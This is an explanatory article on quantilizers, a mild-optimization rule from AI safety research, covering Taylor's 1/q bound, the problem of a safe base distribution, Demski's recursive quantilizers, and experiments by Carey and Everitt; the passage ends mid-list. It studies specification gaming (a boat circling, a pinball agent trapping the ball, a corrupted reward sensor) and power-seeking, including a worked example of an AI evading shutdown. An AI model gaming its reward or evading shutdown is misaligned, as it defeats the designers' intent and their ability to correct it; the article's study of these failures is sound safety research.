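# Jessica Taylor's quantilizers: later discussion and criticism

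## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an AI system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions, instead of taking the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, summarizes the main results. Taylor presented her paper at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in 2016.

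Quantilizers are a form of mild optimization, also called soft optimization. These methods limit how hard a system pursues a goal, to avoid the extreme actions that full optimization leads to. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### How a score goes wrong

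Suppose a school district pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Among ordinary teachers, scores and learning go together, so the measure looks sound. But a teacher who wants the largest bonus has quicker ways to raise scores than teaching well, such as drilling past papers or altering answer sheets. The very highest scores then come from classrooms where scores have little to do with learning.

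This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize it hard. In the original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people use it to control something.

AI systems have run into the same problem in small ways. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) lists several cases. In a boat-racing game, one agent learned to circle endlessly to hit a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Taylor gives an example with higher stakes, an agent that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

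The proxy utility, U, is the score the designers wrote down. The hidden cost, C, is the harm that the score misses, so an action's true value is U − C. A maximizer takes the action with the highest U. If a few actions out of millions have a high U only because their C is enormous, a thorough search for high U will find them.

### The rule, step by step

Besides U, a quantilizer needs a base distribution, D, and a fraction, q, between 0 and 1. D assigns probabilities to a range of actions, and the designers assume that actions drawn from D are rarely harmful.

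1. List the actions with their probabilities under D.
2. Rank them by U.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under D add up to q.
4. Draw one action at random from that group, in proportion to D.

With q = 1, the agent samples its actions from D. As q approaches 0, it comes close to taking the best-scoring action that D can produce. Taylor suggested that D might reflect how likely a human is to take each action, which would make the agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

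This invented example has four plans for raising a school's test scores. D stands for what schools ordinarily do, and q is 0.2.

| Plan | Probability under D | U (points gained) | C | Probability for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the answer sheets | 0.001 | 30 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Drill past papers | 0.100 | 10 | 4 | 0.500 |
| Tutor pupils in small groups | 0.200 | 8 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Teach the usual lessons | 0.699 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

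The agent has no access to the column for C. It fills its 20% from the top, taking all of the first plan, all of the second, and as much of the tutoring as still fits (0.099 out of 0.200). Dividing each share by 0.2 gives the last column. Carey's formal definition likewise gives the action on the boundary whatever probability is left over.

In a realistic problem nobody can write out the list, but as long as q is not too small, a program can draw many samples from D, score each one, and choose at random among the top fraction q. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler related method that draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score.

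### The 1/q bound

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses a heap of apples to illustrate why this should be safer. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples. Now suppose there are 1,000 apples, ranked by looks, and the rotten one looks best. Someone who takes the best-looking apple will get the rotten one, while someone who picks at random from the best-looking 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it.

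The general result takes two lines. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The last step of the procedure divides probabilities by q and never does anything else to raise them, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a)·C(a) over all actions. If C is never negative, replacing each Q(a) with the larger number D(a)/q can only increase that sum, and so

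E_Q(C) ≤ E_D(C)/q,

where E_Q and E_D stand for averages under the quantilizer and under D. The assumption that C is never negative matters here. Where C is negative, meaning that an action is better than its score, the replacement could make the sum smaller and the inequality would not follow.

By this bound, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of D has at most 10 times D's expected hidden cost, and one that uses the top 1% has at most 100 times. The same holds for the probability of any particular catastrophe. If actions drawn from D cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. This is true even if nobody knows what the catastrophe is or which actions lead to it. But the bound is only useful if D is safe enough. If actions drawn from D cause the catastrophe one time in a hundred, the bound allows a quantilizer with q = 0.01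 to cause it every time.

Returning to the school, the mean hidden cost under D is 0.5, and the effect of different choices of q looks like this.

| Rule | Expected U | Expected C | Upper limit on expected C | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate D (q = 1) | 4.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.53 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.2 | 9.11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.61 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 50 | −1.6 |
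| Maximize U | 30.0 | 100 | 500 | −70 |

A moderate q achieves nearly twice the true value of imitation. A small q does worse than imitation, and the designers would not notice from the score, because expected U keeps rising as q decreases in the table. *Embedded Agency* warns of this problem: adjusting the setting for acceptable risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

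Designers who can establish an upper bound k on the mean hidden cost under D can use it to choose q. The quantilizer's expected true value is at least E_Q(U) − k/q, which they can compute for each q. With k = 0.5, this lower bound is 6.61 for q = 0.2 and −38 for q = 0.01. In 2016 Taylor added that, if doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when the lower bound is positive.

Carey explains why it should be possible to bound a cost that nobody specified when D comes from human demonstrations. A good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will still demonstrate the required behaviour. For example, people who forget to tell a system not to falsify records mostly do not falsify records themselves.

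### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Imitation with a small random chance of maximizing would also be a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and so would many other mixtures. Taylor proved that quantilization is the best of them in one specific sense. Suppose the designers know nothing about C except that it is never negative and what its mean is under D. Then no other strategy with the same worst-case bound on cost achieves a higher expected U. In symbols, for any strategy S,

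if S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, then E_S(U) ≤ E_Q(U).

The condition on S is equivalent to requiring the same worst-case bound. Take any strategy and find the action whose probability it raises the most relative to D, say by a factor of m. The designers don't know where the hidden cost lies, so all of it could fall on that action, which would make the strategy's expected cost m times the expected cost under D. To guarantee a factor of at most 1/q for every C, a strategy must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q.

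To get the most U with a separate cap on each action, an agent gives the best-scoring action all the probability its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the actions used so far account for a share q of D, and the result is the quantilizer.

The theorem rules out some natural alternatives. One is to reward an agent for a weighted sum of a high score and closeness to human behaviour. As Carey points out, an agent that maximizes such a sum still chooses a single action. Where actions form a continuum, D gives any single action a probability of zero, so the factor m is infinite and the possible loss has no limit. Another common alternative is a KL penalty, a training term that penalizes a model for the average log-ratio between its own probabilities and those of a reference model. It limits only an average, so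 a rare action can still become far more likely than it was under the reference model, whereas the quantilizer's cap applies to each action.

This is a worst-case argument, so its strength depends on how little the designers know about where the harms lie. The proof is based on an adversary who places the hidden cost wherever it does the most damage. Designers who know more might find a better rule, and Carey later worked out which rules are best under other assumptions about C.

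### Taylor's own caveats and options

Quantilization is a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer to do the job is an excellent way to get a good-enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if it is a bizarre action under D. Likewise, a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under D, however useful it would be for the goal. According to *Embedded Agency*, however, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or creates new agents.

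So a great deal depends on D, as Taylor acknowledged. Her paper considers learning D by training a model on the actions people take. Later writers strongly questioned whether anyone can obtain a trustworthy D this way.

Repeated decisions cause a different problem. If an agent quantilizes each of n rounds separately, a sequence of actions can become (1/q)^n times as likely as under D. Suppose an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and its score is the sum, with D uniform and q equal to one eighth. If it quantilizes each round separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1, and any pair in that range becomes 64 times as likely as under D. If it treats the pair as a single action, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

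This is harmless when the hidden costs of the rounds add up, because the 1/q bound then also holds for the total. Taylor argued in 2015 that the assumption is dangerous, using the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. If D tosses a fair coin for each trade, each trade has a probability of one half, so no way of choosing it can more than double that probability. Yet the right sequence of trades would write and launch a hostile AI. Taylor did not expect separate quantilization to produce that sequence, but she argued that a rule that checks costs one round at a time would permit it.

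The safe course is to quantilize once, over whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The designers then need D to be a distribution over policies, and a policy for a long task is a far bigger object than a single action.

Taylor also worried about butterfly effects, the long chains of consequences that follow from ordinary acts. Perhaps most things people do turn out either very good or very bad in the long run, and a sufficiently intelligent system could predict which. If half of all ordinary actions carried a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000, the harms and benefits would cancel on average for someone who imitates D. But a quantilizer picks from the top fraction of actions ranked by U, and that fraction could lie entirely in the harmful half, leaving no benefits to offset the harms.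 Taylor left open how serious this is in practice.

The paper's most hopeful suggestion is a variant Taylor called targeted impact. According to MIRI's summary, designers who require low impact only in a specified domain, rather than overall, may gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. The variant assumes that designers can say where the agent must not have large effects, and that the harms missing from their score would occur there. A system that designs a medicine could then have a very large effect on the disease, as long as its side effects on everything else stayed close to those of ordinary human designs.

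In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn wrote that the section on targeted impact ends with exactly the same condition as the section before it, so it seems to produce the same algorithm, and that he could not see where the improvement came from. The most likely explanation is that the rule stays the same and only the assumption about C changes. If so, a quantilizer can have large intended effects, but lowering q still raises the limit on every unintended harm by the full factor.

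In the February 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far and wrote that it had received little attention in the field. He thought this was partly because researchers were unclear about which formal problem it solves that other algorithms do not.

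## Where would a safe base distribution come from?

Taylor's theorem assumes a safe D and does not supply one. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked where "trusted" distributions come from, how designers would estimate the expected error under D, and how they would choose an acceptable level of risk.

The right choice of q depends on how safe D is. If designers estimate the chance of a catastrophe under D at c and will accept a chance of r, the 1/q bound implies that they should set q = c/r. If the true chance under D is 100 times their estimate, the risk may be 100 times what they accepted. If c is larger than r, no q is safe enough, because imitating D is already too dangerous.

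Vetting the agent's proposals one by one would not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant doubted that any judge, human or machine, can reliably spot flaws in proposals that a strong search has optimized to look good to that judge. With a trusted D, designers vouch for a whole range of actions before any search begins.

### Copying people

Taylor suggested learning D from what people do. Rohin Shah was fairly hopeful about this when he covered her paper in 2019 in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of AI alignment research. If a quantilizer picks from the best one-millionth of the plans a person might make, the only side effects it could reliably cause are those that a person had at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing. Shah thought it quite plausible that this excludes really bad outcomes.

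A commenter under that issue asked how anyone would get such a D. A model that predicts people very well will give nearly all the probability to one action in a given situation, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the model predicts people badly, the probability it gives to other actions reflects the model's flaws more than the person's habits.

Suppose a model gives 99.9% probability to one action and spreads the other 0.1% over the alternatives. With q = 0.01, even if every alternative scores higher than the predicted action, the alternatives fill only a tenth of the top 1%, so the agent takes the predicted action at least nine times in ten. To get other actions much more often, designers need a q of around 0.001 or less. The agent then draws mostly from the alternatives, where the model's errors matter most. Shah's one-in-a-million quantilizer could draw entirely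 from them.

The commenter considered having the person act unpredictably on purpose, but could not see how anyone would do it. The person who replied had no great answer either, but pointed out that people often miss plans they could have made because they happen to think of something else, not because they reject the plans as bad. So a good model could predict the action of the person being modeled many times, from slightly different starting points. It could change the order of a list of options, make the room a little warmer or colder, or suppose that the person had just thought of some random words. The distribution of predicted actions would then serve as D.

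The respondent also pointed out that this method can make decisions worse. For example, changing the temperature of the room would worsen a decision about whether to wear a jacket. They thought such changes would be fine in most cases, and that designers might choose different ones for different domains. But being fine in most cases is not enough for the 1/q bound, which is useless once the share of changes that lead the person to do something catastrophic reaches q. A useful change has to affect which ideas occur to people without affecting how well they judge those ideas, and nobody in the exchange had a general way to find such changes.

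### Giving every outcome the same weight

Designers without a good model of people could give every outcome the same probability. A uniform D needs no data but contains no information about which outcomes are safe. Alex Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists quantilizers over uniformly weighted outcomes among the decision rules that tend to seek power. Seeking power here means keeping many options open, for example by gaining resources or avoiding deactivation.

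*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the general theorem and introduces it with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. An agent that maximizes a utility function over endings chooses death only if death has the highest utility. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent stay alive. So each utility function that leads to death has two rearranged versions that lead to survival.

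The theorem extends this counting to any decision rule that takes a setting as input, such as a utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here death and survival. The rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are n rearrangements of the setting that

1. make B more likely than A,
2. give a setting that the rule allows as input, and
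3. never produce the same setting twice, even from different starting points.

It follows that among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

Under a uniform D, swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps the probabilities that a quantilizer gives them, which is why the counting works. A D learned from people breaks this symmetry. In an invented example, an AI system accepting shutdown takes the place of the ghost, and two ways of evading shutdown take the place of the two fruits. People in the system's position would accept shutdown 98% of the time and try each way of evading it 1% of the time. The probability that a quantilizer accepts shutdown then depends on D, q and where U ranks shutdown among the three outcomes.

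| Rank of shutdown under U | Uniform D, q = 0.5 | Human D, q = 0.5 | Human D, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

Under the uniform D, evasion is the more likely result in two of the three rows, as survival is in Pac-Man. With the human D and q = 0.5, the agent nearly always accepts shutdown, regardless of how U ranks it. No rearrangement meets the first condition, so the theorem does not apply. This fits MIRI's argument that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under D.

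But at q = 0.01, either way of evading shutdown is common enough to fill the top fraction by itself, and the agent behaves like a maximizer again. A human base distribution D protects against a behaviour only if q is well above that behaviour's probability under D.

Turner's result is therefore a good reason to avoid a uniform D, but it has little direct bearing on quantilizers that imitate people. The "most" in the theorem is a count of rearranged utility functions, and designers don't pick theirs at random from these. The theorem's condition is only a sufficient one, so a quantilizer that doesn't meet it might still seek power for some other reason.

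### Favouring actions with little impact

In the newsletter discussion, a commenter also proposed building D without any model of people, weighting each action according to how little it changes the world. The commenter suggested measuring this with attainable utility preservation, a method developed in Turner's thesis that penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to complete a range of other tasks. For instance, a robot that spills paint on a factory floor makes many other goals harder to reach. The penalty made agents more cautious in Turner's experiments, which used small grid worlds and larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. It worked even when the other tasks were randomly generated.

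Someone asked what this would add to ordinary training on U with the penalty included. The proposer answered that a quantilizer's internal search would also be mild, which might prevent problems from parts of the system that optimize for their own goals. The proposer had not thought much further about how the agent would behave.

A clearer advantage of the quantilizer is that it caps each action's probability, however high the action scores. With an impact penalty, a high enough score can outweigh any amount of impact.

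The weights are hard to choose because the designers would need to know roughly how many disruptive actions there are to make such actions rare as a group. Suppose 100 quiet actions have a weight of 1 each and a million disruptive ones have a weight of 0.001 each. The disruptive actions have a total weight of 1,000, so they make up about 91% of D, although each one is rare. Turner's experiments tested the penalty on agents trained to maximize reward, so they provide no evidence about a D built this way.

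### Learning D with more quantilizers

Demski sketched the idea that a system might learn D for itself in a 2018 forum post, after Lawrence Chan had told him, with some suspicion, about a strategy of "going meta". Under this strategy, if people cannot write down what they value, a machine might learn it from them, and if that goes wrong, the machine might learn how to learn it.

Designers who do not know which base distributions are safe could also have a system search for a safe one, D. Optimizing fully for the safest-looking D would run into Goodhart's law again, so the system should quantilize that search too. This requires a base distribution over possible Ds, which the system must also learn, and so on without end.

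Demski's system would start with very broad guesses and hardly optimize. It would ask people questions, favouring those that settle the most important uncertainties. To keep the levels from multiplying, it would learn one D for all of them, something like the human sense of which ways of doing things are fishy. Demski called this a fairly hopeless idea that he wanted to explore anyway.

Demski worried most that people would be bad at giving the feedback. They can often judge a plan. One level up, they would have to judge whether a distribution contains only plans that U scores correctly, and above that, whether a distribution over such distributions is sound. They would need to look at typical and atypical members, check that the sample was representative, and inspect the code for hidden optimization towards some other goal. He thought this would require a massive advance in tools for understanding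 AI systems. A commenter doubted that advice given at these higher levels for one problem would carry over to others.

In 2020 Demski motivated the idea more fully in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda about how a system could learn correct behaviour without any fully reliable source of information about it. His main example is language. Children hear speech full of slips, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and the rules of grammar have exceptions, but nearly all children learn to tell correct usage from mistakes. A base distribution that copies people also copies the errors they would take back if someone pointed them out. Demski therefore wanted people to be able to correct every part of the system, including how it interprets their corrections.

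The agenda contains a first formal model, in which quantilizers learn U, D and q together. They choose among bundles, each containing a U, a D, a q and an answer to the actual task. To produce a new bundle, a quantilizer takes U from one bundle, D from another and q from a third. The aim is to find a distribution of bundles that another round of this process would leave unchanged.

Demski soon found that this model had no way to reinterpret feedback. It also evaluated the starting distributions only by their later consequences, so harmful reasoning inside them could go unnoticed. His second version, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, replaces the bundles with question-answering systems.

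1. People provide a first D over question-answering systems and a first U for judging them.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution of systems.
3. Two systems drawn independently from it propose the inputs for the next round. One proposes a U and the other a D.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference. The resulting systems then answer the questions that people care about.

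Because the draws are independent, no system evaluates itself. The first round takes all human feedback literally, so people can rule out a bad system by marking it as bad. Later rounds are supposed to work out what people meant. To reduce the computation needed, engineers would train a faster model after each round to approximate its results.

### Why Demski came to doubt the scheme

By the end of the same post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. The 1/q bound covers only one round, but here every round builds on the last. He saw nothing in the process itself that would correct errors, so a bad enough U or D going into a round would produce a bad result.

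The risk could add up quickly because each system depends on two from the round before. After 20 further rounds, a system depends on about a million systems from the first round. If each of those has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being ruinously bad, and nothing later corrects the damage, the final system is more likely than not to be bad. A commenter compared this with evolution, where one generation can make only limited changes but many generations can lead almost anywhere.

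Demski hoped there might be a way around this. If each round proposes a better U and a safer D, later rounds might detect dangers that earlier ones could only hedge against, and the total risk might be very small. He could not show that the improvement would be large enough. In 2019 Shah had also concluded that designers cannot repeat quantilization to reach arbitrarily high levels of ability. He hoped that people would learn from powerful AI systems and become more capable while staying as safe as before. Their behaviour would then provide a better D for the next quantilizer.

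Demski's other main doubt applies even to the first round. Good question-answering systems are rare in D, so q has to be very small to select them. But a random draw from D might also produce a system with coherent values that are badly wrong, and there are many more ways for values to be wrong than right. Suppose one draw in a billion gives a good system and one in a thousand gives a coherent but dangerous one. A quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to pick out the good systems, while c is one in a thousand. Then c/q is a million, and the bound gives no protection. The quantilizer would avoid the dangerous systems only if U gave them low scores, and designers use quantilizers because they do not trust U that far.

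### Demski's repairs and Shah's objections

Demski proposed two repairs in the comments under the post. One is to start from a system that people already trust and let D contain only systems close to it. It is then enough that small changes to a good system are rarely catastrophic, even if good systems are rare among all possible systems.

But designers would need a measure of closeness. Two neural networks can have nearly the same weights and behave very differently, so Demski suggested comparing their answers. Even then, a system might differ only in the U it proposes for the next round, and that U might favour reversing the system's values one round later. To catch this, the measure would also have to compare the successors each system would choose, and the successors those would choose in turn. Each extra step makes it harder to draw samples from D.

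The other repair is to require every new system to beat its predecessors, perhaps on several measures at once, and to stop when the process cannot safely find a better one. Demski suggested, for example, that each round should halve the chance of a catastrophe. If the risks add up, the total then stays below twice the risk of the first round. However, he had not worked out how risk accumulates, and the earlier systems would be estimating it, so a single bad estimate could ruin everything after it.

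Both repairs need a trustworthy system to start with. The first samples around it, and the second relies on it to judge catastrophic risk well. The repairs make D easier to find only if such a system is easier to get than a safe D, and Demski gave no argument that it is.

Shah was sceptical of the scheme because he doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. They often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier. He replied that the system should be able to use feedback at any level but would not need it at every level, since a lesson about not manipulating people, for instance, should carry over from one level to the rest.

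Shah also objected that the ideal version receives all its feedback at the beginning, and that early mistakes might lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. Demski proposed restarting training whenever people add feedback, so that the first round always uses all of it. He admitted that this would be intractable in practice and that real systems could only approximate it. Shah still thought early feedback could lock in a bad interpretation, and they left the point unsettled.

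Demski and Shah disagreed most about how much a method has to achieve. Demski wanted one that would still work for arbitrarily capable systems. Shah thought such a method increasingly unlikely, and expected that a good-enough way of interpreting feedback could work for systems well beyond human ability, as long as people could notice failures and fix them. Demski worried that people would misjudge how capable a system was and trust safeguards that were no longer adequate for it.

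Shah suggested letting a system act freely only in situations on an approved list, having it follow a safe baseline policy everywhere else, and lengthening the list over time. Such a baseline should be easier to find than a D for a quantilizer, because it can be as unhelpful as stopping to ask a person, whereas D has to include actions good enough to be worth selecting.

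## When does the guarantee hold, and what did experiments show?

Taylor's guarantee assumes that no action has a true value above its score, so the hidden cost C is never negative. In 2019, Carey worked out which rules are best when that assumption fails. In what he called a robust reward problem, the designers know U, D and an upper bound k on the mean of C under D. They may also know an upper or lower limit on C itself. They aim for the highest expected true value under the most damaging C that fits what they know.

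| What the designers know about C | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| It is never below −c | Quantilize | E_Q(U) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| It is never above c | Imitate D or maximize U, whichever guarantees more | E_D(U) − k or max U − c |
| Nothing beyond its mean under D | Imitate D | E_D(U) − k |

### Hidden costs with a lower limit

Taylor's own case is the first row with c = 0. Suppose k = 1, and U averages 5 under D, 20 in the top 10% and 60 in the top 1%. The last column of this table shows what happens if actions can also be up to 1 point better than their scores.

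| q | Mean U | k/q | Guarantee if C ≥ 0 | Guarantee if C ≥ −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 100 | −40 | −139 |

If the cost C is never negative, the top 10% is the best of the three choices. If unseen benefits of even 1 point are possible, imitation does better than the top 10%, because benefits can offset harms in the average. A mean cost of 1 under D might combine small benefits from most actions with very large harms from a few, and the quantilizer might select those few.

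When C is never negative, the guarantee is positive only if the top fraction q of actions contributes more than k to the mean of U under D; otherwise, q is too small. Here the top 10% contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than k = 1, but the top 1% contributes only 0.6. As q shrinks, this contribution falls towards zero for any U with a finite mean, so Carey ruled out near-full optimization whenever k is above zero. If all actions score about the same, moving away from D adds risk without a meaningful gain. Quantilizing is worthwhile when D contains a fairly common group of actions that score far better than the rest.

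### Hidden costs with an upper limit, or none

Now suppose that harms can't exceed c but actions may be far better than their scores. A quantilizer with q below 1 leaves some actions out. In the worst case, one of those has a hidden benefit so large that the mean cost under D stays within k even if every action the quantilizer might take has cost c. The quantilizer then guarantees only E_Q(U) − c. A maximizer guarantees the highest U minus c, which is at least as much. If the highest U in the example is 100, maximizing also guarantees more than imitation as long as c is below 96.

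If hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, any departure from D can be ruinous. Suppose two actions each have probability 0.5 under D, and a strategy changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. If the favoured action has a hidden cost of M and the other a hidden benefit of M, the mean cost is zero under D but 0.02M under the strategy. M can be arbitrarily large, so the strategy has no guarantee. The same argument applies to every strategy other than D, including a quantilizer with q = 0.99.

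Carey thought this third case was the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because the butterfly effects that had worried Taylor could be astronomically good or bad. He was somewhat reassured that imitation remains safe in theory, and suggested work on systems that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulations. Their drawback is that they would basically think faster than people, but not better.

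For narrower tasks, he thought Taylor's assumption might be reasonable if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, people convey everything important through either U or their demonstrations, and the AI does not make rare, hugely beneficial side effects any rarer. He considered it an open question whether useful real tasks meet these conditions, and looked to experiments for an answer.

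### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, modified so that U was a poor guide to what he wanted. He treated an agent's whole policy as one action. For each quantilizer, he ranked complete human demonstrations by U, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy those. He compared quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with a network that copied all the demonstrations and an agent that learned to maximize U by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

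| Task | Demonstrations | U | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus one point for every time step until the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

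The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. This was easy to achieve because Carey chose scores that a maximizer could exploit. Imitation was harder to beat, and only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did so. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

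Hopper suited the method because U was informative within D and unreliable outside it, which is the situation quantilizers are meant for. Among the human players, leaning forward correlated with hopping well, so the demonstrations with the highest U were also better ones. The score became misleading only when an agent pursued it beyond anything the players had done.

The theory had pointed instead to Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because C cannot be negative there. Carey noted two gaps between the theorem and the experiments: the agents learned from samples of D without access to D itself, and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer. Both gaps were probably large in Video Pinball, where 1% of the demonstrations is about four games. Lowering q did not even clearly raise U there, so the result is better evidence of how hard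 it is to copy a few games than of whether the 1/q bound holds.

### A quantilizer that chooses among states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that used no human demonstrations. It studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, for example because a robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The quantilizing agent explores every state of its environment, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its D is therefore uniform over states, and δ is a minimum observed reward instead of a fraction of D.

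They used the letter q for the number of corrupt states, which has nothing to do with a quantilizer's q, so m replaces it here. Suppose that m of the N states are corrupt, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can reach any state and stay in it. Suppose also that good states are plentiful, in the sense that at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, for every δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the cut-off, and the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). In the worst case, a corrupt state is worth nothing and any other state that passes is worth only δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

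δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best cut-off is δ = 1 − √(m/N). The agent's regret is how far its average true reward falls short of what a fully informed agent could get. With this cut-off, regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt (m/N = 0.001), the bound is about 0.06. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps per run, and the quantilizing agent was tested with cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The third column below shows what an agent would average if it chose among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles with equal probability.

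| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning (a standard method) | Expected from a fair draw | True reward, quantilizing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed on it. No tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three cut-offs should have selected the same tiles. With one goal tile, however, the cut-offs gave very different results, which suggests that the agents did not follow the simple rule closely in that case.

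Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies instead. Choosing at random from high-scoring policies may not help, because many of them could get their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. This agent has to evaluate every policy first, and they described it as unsuitable for practical use.

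### What happens over many choices

The problem Taylor warned about with repeated decisions becomes serious after only a few steps. If an agent makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely as under D. If a disaster takes ten particular steps and has a probability of one in a trillion under D, the agent could cause it one time in a hundred. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans, with the same q, would limit the probability to one in 100 billion.

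If the choices are independent and their hidden costs simply add up, the expected total rises at most tenfold, however many choices there are.

Many real tasks fall between these two cases. Costs may add up over time, but early choices affect which situations come later. An agent could keep choosing fairly ordinary actions and end up in situations that people rarely reach, where nobody has much evidence that D is safe.

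A Markov decision process is a standard model of such tasks. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each state, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Vanessa Kosoy (2018) showed how to find the best quantilizer-like policy in this model, completing work begun in an earlier post. She called such policies quantilal.

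Here D is a reference policy, such as what a person would do in each state. An unknown, non-negative penalty applies in each state, and its average under the reference policy is at most k. Write Z_π(s) for the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and Z_D(s) for the reference policy's share. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share π has raised by the largest factor. The guaranteed value of π is therefore

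E_π(U) − k · max_s [Z_π(s)/Z_D(s)].

For example, if k = 0.1 and the policy spends 30% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 3%, the ratio is 10 and the deduction is at least 1. If the policy visits a state that the reference policy never visits, there is no guarantee. The largest ratio plays the same role as 1/q in the ordinary quantilizer. But the agent can't just take the top fraction of states, because it can only reach them through the transitions that the environment allows.

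Kosoy turned the search for the best policy into a linear program, a type of optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

1. For every state and action, introduce an unknown for the share of time that the agent spends in that state taking that action. Add one more unknown, V, for the guaranteed value.
2. Require the shares to be non-negative, add up to 1 and fit the transition probabilities. Set them to zero in states that the reference policy never visits.
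3. For each remaining state, require V to be no more than the average reward minus k times that state's ratio.
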